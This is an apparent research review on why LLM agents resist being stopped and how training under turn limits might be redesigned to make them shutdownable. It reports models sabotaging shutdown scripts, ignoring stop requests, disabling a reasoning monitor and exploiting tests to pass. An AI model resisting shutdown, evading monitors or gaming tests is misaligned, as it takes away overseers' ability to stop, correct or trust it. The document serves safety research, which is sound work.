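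The later journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their own rules, than when it came from the user. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority, so one would expect the opposite, and nobody has a good explanation for the result.

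Schlatter and colleagues suggest that training is a cause, because models try many strategies and learn to get around obstacles to their objectives. Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control* likewise says that current methods seem to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result. This conjecture is about training for success in general and doesn't mention turn limits or timeouts. The experiments compare finished models whose training differed in many ways.

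The setup is more like the off-switch gridworld than a typical training sandbox, where the agent can't change the limit. A model that sabotages the script must therefore have learned something broader than how to deal with turn limits, perhaps from training tasks in which a broken script or missing permission really was an obstacle to remove.

### Whether unclear instructions explain it

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a slightly different version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and came to a different conclusion about the motive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the model received two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, without being told which takes priority. The researchers changed the instructions step by step and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

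| Instructions and situation | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The model counted as complying only if it triggered the shutdown in its next step by requesting another problem. Many of the failures under the original instructions were attempts to submit answers early or save them, and involved no sabotage. The clarified instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. These instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini too, over 500 trials.

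Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind found that this wording worked less well than its own. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, reports that o4-mini prevented the shutdown in about 15% of 100 trials with Palisade's instructions and in none with Google DeepMind's. Such sensitivity to wording is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. But operators can't test every phrasing in advance, so a model that allows shutdown only when the instructions are worded exactly right is still a hazard.

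Some models also seem to have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. An AI judge read Gemini's reasoning in the trials where it didn't comply. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those trials without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a visitor would naturally suspect that an announcement ending the game was another trick.

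Critics replied that a clear instruction only overrides the reasoning behind shutdown resistance. They argued that if a model works out that it can't finish the task once it is off, it has already made the inference that worries safety researchers. A member of the team answered that this inference is narrow, since it concerns one task set by a user, and isn't evidence of a general wish to keep running.

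The narrow version is enough for the question about cutoffs. The algebra at the start requires only that the agent expects to lose something by being stopped. It predicts full compliance once the task is finished, because the agent then has nothing left to lose, and Google DeepMind's last test found full compliance at that point. Any other account in which the agent wants to complete its task makes the same prediction, even if no cutoff ever occurred during training.

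### Acting as if a grader were watching

A comment on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggests an explanation based more directly on training, in which reasoning models act as if they were still in reinforcement learning, with a hidden program about to score the result. In this account, when an instruction conflicts with what would earn a score, the model often does what it expects the program to reward.

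The commenter tested this by rewriting the prompt as a scoring rule. The model would get points for the task unless it received notice of a shutdown, in which case it would get points only for letting the shutdown happen. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 trials each, and codex-mini did so once. In Palisade's tests, warning the model that it would never run again had increased resistance, but when the commenter added that warning to the scoring rule, no model avoided shutdown in more than 2 of 100 trials. The commenter concluded that a survival instinct can't explain the original behaviour, because the rules of a task would not override a real one so easily.

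The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the grader is the cause. Google DeepMind's instructions worked as well without mentioning points, so the scoring rule may have helped simply by stating clearly what the model should do. The commenter had also refined the prompt on two of the tested models.

Other evidence, though not about stop requests, makes it plausible that models think about grading. OpenAI published reasoning from an impossible coding task in which a model considered whether hidden tests might check other parts of its work. A participant in the discussion of *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* argued that models fairly often exploit loopholes in everyday coding too, which would fit a habit carried over from training.

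OpenAI has described a method that could provide a better test. It involves training a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code but another authority, such as the user, prefers a different one, so the model must choose between them. Researchers could write similar documents in which graders reward finished work but operators want the agent to stop. If training on those documents made agents less willing to stop, imagined grading would be a likely cause of refusals.

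### How a habit learned from cutoffs could spread

For cutoffs to cause refusals to stop, the training update must favour finishing before a limit, the model must learn this as a general habit, a stop request must trigger the habit, and the habit must outweigh the model's training to follow instructions. Only the first condition follows from the earlier derivation, and only for some ways of handling cutoffs.

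The best evidence for the next two steps is that models react to signs of an approaching end, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its context anxiety. Agents failed to comply with the unsigned budget warning more often than with any other request, and a few explicitly treated it as a reason to speed up. A model could have learned over many attempts that submitting quickly is rewarded when a budget runs low. If it then reads an order that mentions a budget, the mention of the budget might influence it more than the order does.

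Ordinary outcome rewards already discourage stopping, however developers treat cutoffs. Suppose an agent finishes 80% of its attempts within the limit and gets half of those right. An attempt in which it gives up without a fix earns 0. Under zero scoring or partial masking, cut-off attempts count as 0 in the baseline, which is therefore 0.4, so giving up has an advantage of −0.4. If developers exclude cut-off attempts, the baseline rises to 0.5 and the advantage falls to −0.5. These figures assume that the agent gives up too rarely to change the baseline much. Excluding cutoffs therefore removes the incentive to finish before the limit, but it penalizes abandoning a task slightly more.

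An agent trained this way has never earned a reward for stopping when asked. The same would be true if every attempt had unlimited time. This is probably the most important objection to blaming cutoffs for the agent's reluctance to stop, because the missing reward is a simpler explanation.

Cutoffs also differ from human orders in ways that make the spread less likely. A cutoff gives the agent no order to disobey, the agent usually can't prevent it, and masking weakens the pressure to avoid it. Training to follow instructions, by contrast, directly covers requests from people.

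Differences between models from the same company are also weak evidence that the presence of cutoffs in training doesn't by itself explain refusals. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models an unsigned direct stop request on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of tests, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 always complied. Kimi K2.6 failed in 16% and the newer Kimi K3 in 4%. Related models have probably all faced turn limits and full context windows in training, so exposure to cutoffs can't account for these gaps. The gaps could come from differences in how training treated cutoffs, but they could also come from differences in model size or in training to follow instructions.

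### Whether cutoffs could make agents easier to stop

Frequent cutoffs might also have the opposite effect and make being stopped seem ordinary. An agent whose attempts often end early, with no consequence it could have avoided, has little reason to resist being stopped.

How developers score unfinished work affects an agent's incentive to refuse a request to stop. Under forced submission, a stopped agent's work is graded as it stands for a reduced reward, so the agent loses only the difference between that reward and what it could have earned by continuing. If it would succeed 60% of the time by continuing, and its current work has a 40% chance of passing at half reward, stopping lowers its expected reward by 0.4, instead of the 0.6 it would lose if unfinished work earned nothing. An agent trained this way might keep its work in a usable state and stop more readily.

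The behavior of the OpenAI and Anthropic models on OWE-Bench loosely fits this idea. GPT-6.1 Sol often worked until the harness stopped it, while Fable 5.2 usually stopped before the limit. In ShutdownMod, the older GPT-5.6 Sol complied with every unsigned budget warning, while Fable 5 failed to comply with 70% of them on Terminal-Bench. But the two papers tested different model versions, from only two companies, and Fable 5 almost always complied with the same warning on SWE-bench.

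Another difficulty with the mechanism is that a model never gets to respond to a cutoff, whereas people get used to interruptions by living through them. Silent cutoffs also can't make a model familiar with the wording of a stop order. The effect seems more plausible when the agent continues to act, for example by writing a handover note before a pause. If Google DeepMind is right that a sudden shutdown notice looks like a puzzle, training attempts that routinely include such notices might make them less puzzling.

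### Observations that fit several explanations

The table sets the main findings against four possible causes of refusals.

| Finding | Habit learned from cutoffs | General drive to finish | Doubt about the sender | Unclear priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned budget warnings meet the most non-compliance | Fits | Doesn't explain why budgets matter | Fits in part | Fits |
| Models accept shutdown once the task is done | Fits | Fits | Doesn't explain it | Fits |
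| Signed requests meet far fewer refusals | Fits only if the habit is weak | Fits only if the drive is weak | Fits | Fits in part |
| GPT-4o acknowledges a halt and carries on | Unlikely | Fits | Doesn't explain it | Fits |
| A clear order of priority removes resistance | Fits only if the habit is weak | Fits only if the drive is weak | Doesn't explain it | Fits |

Unclear priorities at least partly explain every row of the table, so they are the best single explanation for now. They explain less well why some agents postponed a stop after confirming that it was genuine, or why codex-mini resisted after Palisade told it that unfinished work was no reason to continue. A drive to finish would explain these cases, and that drive may appear only when instructions are unclear. None of the findings requires a habit learned from cutoffs. The budget warning result comes closest to requiring one,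 but an agent could ignore the warning because it still had 5% of its budget left.

Varying the wording of stop requests could make the proposed comparison of training treatments more informative. If cutoffs cause refusals, agents trained with cut-off runs scored as zero should resist stopping more than agents trained with those runs excluded, and the gap should be wider for a budget warning than for an overseer's order. Equal gaps would be evidence of a more general change in willingness to stop.

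Such an effect would be easier to detect with unsigned requests, because agents refuse them more often. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 independent requests per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, which is closer to the rates for signed requests, would take about 2,300 per group. Researchers should test both kinds, because an agent that refuses even verified requests to stop is more dangerous than one that refuses only when it is unsure who sent them.

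## Training under limits without making interruption costly

Developers can't train agents without limits, but they can choose how much reward an agent loses when it reaches one. Under a good design, the agent would lose little or no reward when something stops it, and it would still learn to finish its work. These aims partly conflict. Some pressure to finish on time is useful because users set deadlines, but for safety, the agent should gain nothing by keeping itself running.

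| Design | Reward lost when stopped | Pressure to finish | Tried on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude cut-off attempts | None on average | None | Yes, mainly for crashes |
| Grade unfinished work at a discount | Part | Some | Yes |
| Warn the agent, then hand over | Part | Some | Only in the form of compaction |
| Hidden random limits, scored 0 | All | Strong | Apparently not |
| Reward compliance with stop requests | None, if the reward is the right size | Unchanged | Apparently not |
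| Make the agent neutral about length | Up to all, but training offsets the incentive to avoid it | Kept within each length | Only on multiple-choice questions |

Apart from the neutrality experiments, no published training run appears to have tested whether any of these designs changes how agents respond to being stopped.

### Excluding or grading unfinished work

Excluding cut-off attempts from training removes the average push towards finishing, but it can still reinforce some ways of avoiding the limit. Suppose finished attempts pass half the time, so the baseline is 0.5, and an agent finds a way to extend its limit. The extended attempts now finish and count in training. If 30% of them pass, their average advantage is −0.2 and training discourages the extension, but if 70% pass, it is +0.2 and training reinforces the extension. Attempts that run long are often stuck, so the first case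 is probably more common. Under zero scoring, the extension raises the expected score in both cases, because a cut-off attempt scores 0.

If attempts that run out of turns are excluded from training, an agent could exploit this by stalling. A wrong submission gets a negative advantage but an excluded attempt gets none, so training favours submitting when the agent is confident and using up the remaining turns when it isn't. Exclusion also wastes the computing spent on those attempts.

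Forced submission at a discount worked well for Song and colleagues, but it reduces the loss without removing it. As with any test-based reward, an agent can exploit it by writing code that passes the tests without fixing the problem.

Developers could remove the loss of reward entirely by giving a stopped agent the average reward it would have received by continuing. To estimate this, they could copy the sandbox and the conversation at the moment of the stop and let several copies continue, though the extra runs would use a lot of compute. If three of five copies passed the tests, the stopped attempt would get a reward of 0.6.

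AI safety researchers call the general approach of compensating an agent for being stopped utility indifference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. A fully compensated repair agent would likewise have no reason to keep the code it is repairing in working order in case of a stop. Forced submission gives it a reason, because the tests run on whatever code exists when the agent is stopped.

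### Warnings, handovers and hidden limits

A handover would let the model prepare for a cutoff. The harness would warn it that the attempt is about to end, allow a turn or two for notes, and start a new agent that continues from the code and the notes. Both agents would share the final reward, so the first would lose only the difference between what it could have achieved and what its successor achieves, as with compaction.

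The agent might ignore the announcement and use its last turns to keep working, or leave a job running in the background. The harness can prevent both by allowing only a note and ending all processes. If the successor starts with a full budget, the first agent can also do very little and still earn the reward. Giving the successor only what remains of a shared budget would restore the incentive to make progress.

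Li and colleagues' training with compaction is the closest test, since it rewards a model for summaries that help it succeed later. It shows that a model can learn to prepare for a break in its work, but in this training the model always continues the same task after the break.

Hidden limits that vary from attempt to attempt would stop an agent from timing its work to a known cutoff. But if cut-off attempts score 0, these limits also create a steady incentive to hurry. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of ending the attempt without reward. A fix that takes 20 turns then has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of being completed, and one that takes 40 turns has about a 67% chance. A discount of 1% per turn would reduce the rewards for the same fixes from 1 to about 0.82 and 0.67. The average reward is the same in both cases, and so is the incentive to hurry, but the discount doesn't interrupt any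 attempts and adds less random variation to the rewards.

The case for varying limits is stronger when the agent is told its limit, because it can then learn to pace itself, as Ma and colleagues' reasoning model did. Hiding the limit prevents this and may also encourage agents to look for clues about when their runs will end.

### Rewarding speed without a cutoff

Developers can partly separate encouraging speed from penalizing interruption by excluding from training any attempts that hit a limit and slightly discounting the reward for later success. Reaching the limit then brings no penalty, but the agent still has a reason to be quick.

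*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested discounts on models that solve mathematics problems. On average, models trained with a discount were as accurate as those trained without one and gave shorter answers. However, for each model, the paper reports the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that matched or exceeded ordinary training in accuracy. The result therefore shows that a discount can shorten answers without reducing accuracy, but finding the right one takes several training runs. When the discount was too strong, the models favoured short answers even when this reduced their success.

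The right discount per turn depends on how an agent works. Suppose a careful style gets 80% of its finished attempts right in 50 turns, and a fast style gets 60% right in 20 turns. A discount of 1% per turn makes their average discounted scores almost equal, at 0.48 for the careful style and 0.49 for the fast one. A discount of 0.5% puts the careful style clearly ahead, at 0.62 to 0.54.

Discounting can also penalize agents for checking their work. *ProCredit* (2026), which rewards agents for progress during a task, proves that an extra turn that changes nothing delays every later reward, an effect it calls a length tax. Running the tests once more leaves the code unchanged, so it lowers the agent's expected discounted reward unless it raises the chance of success enough to compensate. In ProCredit's experiments, discounting shortened attempts at easy, medium and hard tasks.

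Explicit length penalties can do more damage. *DARTS* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, reports that a larger length penalty lowered performance on later tests by 2% to 7%. The method instead trains on a mixture of the shortest and longest answers in each group, so it can still reward long answers that are correct.

Late work can still fairly score 0 when the deadline is part of the task, a distinction Pardo and colleagues draw. This scoring gives the agent a reason to move the deadline, so the agent should have no access to the clock that enforces it.

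### Stop requests inside training tasks

The designs so far contain no instruction to stop. Developers could have the harness insert a verified stop request into some attempts and reward the agent for complying. Even Thorstad, who doubts many arguments about shutdown, agrees that agents should get ample experience of such requests during training.

Compliance is fairly easy to score. In his mid-task tests, Munirathinam counted an agent as having stopped only if it ran no further commands, and he separately recorded whether its final message mentioned the halt. A training reward could require both, so that an agent that happens to finish at the right moment doesn't get credit for obeying.

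Choosing the size of the reward is harder. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, whether it works for 20 turns or 60, and there is a 1% chance of a request arriving on each turn. If the agent always complies, its average reward is as follows.

| Reward for complying | 20-turn attempts | 60-turn attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

To avoid giving an agent a reason to rush or stall, the reward for complying with a request to stop must equal what the agent would have earned without the request, which differs from task to task. If complying earns nothing, the agent does better by finishing before a request can arrive, and if it earns the full reward, the agent does better by stalling until one does.

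*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes the same dilemma in a version of the off-switch grid where the agent can refuse a shutdown request. If training penalises refusal, the agent does best by pressing the button that prevents requests, but if training rewards acceptance, it does best by repeatedly returning to the interruption tile to trigger them.

One way around this would be to train only on what the model writes after the request. Researchers could add requests to recorded attempts, as Biyani and colleagues do in their tests, then sample several replies to each and compare them. The update would then reinforce stopping without directly reinforcing whatever the agent did earlier to cause or prevent the request. But it wouldn't directly teach the agent to leave the stop mechanism alone.

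Hudson's own solution also covers that. The agent may refuse any request without penalty, so it gains nothing by pressing the button. Training rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse all requests, and adds a small bonus if the agent accepts them. For example, the direct route might be worth 40 points without interruptions and the detour to the button 35, with a request coming half of the time and a bonus of 1.

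| Behaviour | Original reward, on average | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses requests | 40 | 40 |
| Direct route, accepts requests | 20 | 41 |
| Detour to the button, refuses requests | 35 | 35 |
| Detour to the button, accepts requests | 35 | 36 |

The direct route with acceptance goes from the worst choice to the best. The agent loses nothing by stopping, because it receives the reward when it chooses an action, not when it reaches the target. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal leads to the same actions as the original until a request arrives.

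In the off-switch grid, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained with ordinary rewards, with bonuses for accepting requests or with a rule that forced acceptance almost never did. In a second grid, an agent earned reward for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change to its goal. A large bonus for accepting changes worked nearly as well there, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for fruit it could pick under supervision.

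Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found such a plan. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases, but in only 1.0% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, so the new goal made them accept oversight without making them honest. This experiment changed only the prompt. Training with the transformed reward would need an estimate of the value of each action, which GRPO doesn't produce.

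### Learning when to stop and when to carry on

Training on stop requests could make agents quit too readily. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) measures a related skill on 97 multi-stage analysis tasks, where an agent should stop if an earlier stage has failed and otherwise continue. When the instructions counted a justified stop as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the thirteen agents still stopped correctly in less than half of the cases that called for it, so pressure to complete the task can't fully explain why agents fail to stop.

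The researchers repeated the test on 32 matched tasks. Permission to stop helped Astra again, raising its average from 2.3 to 10.0 correct pairs out of 16. An explicit rule for stopping worked for one of the two models without losing useful progress, but the other model lost more progress with the rule than with permission. The agents were judging for themselves whether to stop, not responding to an order, but the results suggest that training on stop requests should include similar attempts in which the agent should carry on, such as ones with forged orders in a file.

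The requests should probably also arrive mid-task. *DeRail* (2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations and follow spoken-style instructions. After its researchers fine-tuned a robot model on the instruction "remain still", the robot often failed to stop when that instruction arrived partway through another task. If its gripper was already close to an object, it tended to grasp the object anyway. The researchers suggest that this is because demonstrations rarely show a robot that close to an object doing anything else. When they trained models on successful switches between instructions, using only the part after the new instruction, the models got better at switching, even when the new instruction came later in the task than it had in training. Robots that imitate demonstrations differ from coding agents that learn from rewards, but in both cases following an instruction at the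 start of a task may be poor practice for following one in the middle.

Little evidence suggests that developers train language-model agents to decide when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems in which one agent directs others, found none that directly trains the lead agent to decide when to end the work. The systems stop either after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check reports success.

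If developers start to train agents on stop requests, the results will become harder to test. Biyani and colleagues warn that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data, and a good score may then reflect only familiarity with them. Their method can use recordings from new benchmarks, which would reduce this problem.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

A more ambitious proposal is to train agents so that they have no preference about when they stop. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, sets out the theory. A trajectory here is everything an agent does until it shuts down, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

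1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent offered a short run and a long run would pick a length at random, then do as well as it could within that length.

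Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown half of the time, because outside training it is never certain how long it will run. It can only make early shutdown more or less likely, and an agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to give anything up to change their odds. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late |
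|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting yields more on average, 1.8 against 1.2, even though it uses up one paperclip. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, so the neutral agent allows it. Thornley proves that POST leads to this behaviour under further conditions that we can expect a competent agent to meet. The argument requires that resisting use up some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its goal.

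### The DReST reward

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row, without any memory of its earlier tries, and earns less for a length that it has already chosen often. In the simulated grids where they tested it, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

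where c is the value of the coin, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, i is the number of the current try, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose that the agent has chosen the long run every time so far. If it then collects everything it can, it earns:

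| Try | Long run again | Switch to the short run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Alternating between lengths would earn a high reward, but the agent can't tell which try it is on, so its best option is to choose at random. Over 64 tries, an agent that always picks the same length earns a total reward of about 19, and one that picks either length with equal probability earns about 67. Dividing by m keeps the long run from earning more reward just because it leads to bigger coins.

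Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents with no neural network. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Ten trained with DReST pressed it about half the time and took the best available coin either way. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, after 131,072 tries.

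The reward doesn't need an exact value for m. In a further test, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the choice between two lengths, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a fixed choice. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for coin values from 0.1 to 10. That is a loose standard, since an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

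### Larger agents and language models

To test whether neutrality carries over to new situations, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents with an ordinary reward scored close to 0. On the new grids, the DReST agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available within their chosen length than the ordinary agents did. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

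They also trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training questions described a task and offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. The models then answered 500 new questions on other kinds of task, followed by 500 questions of a different type. In this second set, a model could make early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score for any given run length. Doing so always raised the expected score, as in the paperclip example.

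| Average probability | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

The second row matters more, because the models had no training on such questions. The training roughly halved how often they gave something up for a later shutdown. Both ended well below 50%, so the drop wasn't only due to more random answers. But the theory predicts a rate of zero, and the trained models stayed well above that. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown in control questions where doing so would have improved its score for every length. In an earlier test of a smaller Llama model, with questions about influencing a human overseer, the training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

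The experiments use multiple-choice questions, and Cullen and colleagues read the models' probabilities for each option instead of letting the models act, so the results don't show what a trained agent would do forty turns into a software repair. They plan tests on agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench.

### Whether neutrality fits a fixed budget

In ordinary training with a turn limit, DReST would leave the agent's reward unchanged. The agent can't change the limit, so only one trajectory length is available and k is 1. The number of earlier choices of that length is then always i − 1, so the exponent is 0.

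This assumes that length means the time until shutdown, not the time until the agent submits. An agent that submits on turn 20 of 60 has finished early, but nobody has shut it down. If developers measured length by turns until submission, DReST would reward the agent for varying how long it takes, which no user wants. When length means time until shutdown, neutrality is compatible with deadlines. Thornley and colleagues note that a discount can still make agents prefer to finish sooner.

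To use DReST, developers would have to let the agent choose between limits, for example with a tool that extends an attempt from 60 turns to 120. Training already includes separate attempts at the same task, as DReST requires, but eight attempts give a weak signal. With λ = 0.9, an agent that always chooses the same limit earns a total reward of about 6.7 over those attempts, and one that chooses at random earns about 8.0, so developers would need a smaller λ or more attempts.

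Dividing by m is a bigger obstacle. A coin grid has a known maximum for each length, but the best success rate on a software problem is unknown. Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, and their test with unequal coins shows that large errors in the estimate are tolerable. But some bugs are impossible to fix in 60 turns. The maximum for the short limit is then 0, so the formula divides by zero, and no adjustment can make a short attempt earn a reward. Developers would have to use tasks that the agent can sometimes solve under either limit.

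### Objections and replies

The main published criticism is that neutral agents perform worse. Thorstad points out that an agent can often do more good in a longer run, yet a neutral agent picks the short run half of the time, however much more the long one offers. If an agent solves 60% of tasks with the extended limit and 40% without it, choosing at random gives 50%. Thorstad calls this loss a high safety tax and doubts that it is justified while the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is limited.

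Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness counts only performance within the chosen length, and leave the broader question to later experiments. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still plan ahead. Given a choice between earning $1 now and $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between, a suitably trained neutral agent would wait for the $3. It would refuse only to use resources to change how long it runs. This doesn't remove the loss in Thorstad's example, where the gain comes from the extension itself. For an agent with a limited number of turns, the loss may be acceptable, since operators can grant more turns.

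A neutral agent may also be reckless, because it ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, but theft almost certainly leads to early shutdown and the loss of a further $100. A neutral agent that cares only about money steals. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down without resistance and retrain it to avoid theft. That is reasonable for small mistakes but less so for a single action that does irreversible harm.

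Hudson objects that neutral agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain, and so may still put effort into plans for after the command. Thornley's theory lets developers set how much weight each trajectory length gets, which could make such plans less attractive, though nobody has tested this in a trained agent.

Neutrality may also be as hard to instil reliably as good behaviour in general, which would make it a poor safeguard for when other training fails. Thornley and colleagues expect it to be easier, because the length of a run is simple to measure and the condition doesn't depend on complicated human values. The results for language models give this limited support, since neutrality only partly carried over to a new type of question.
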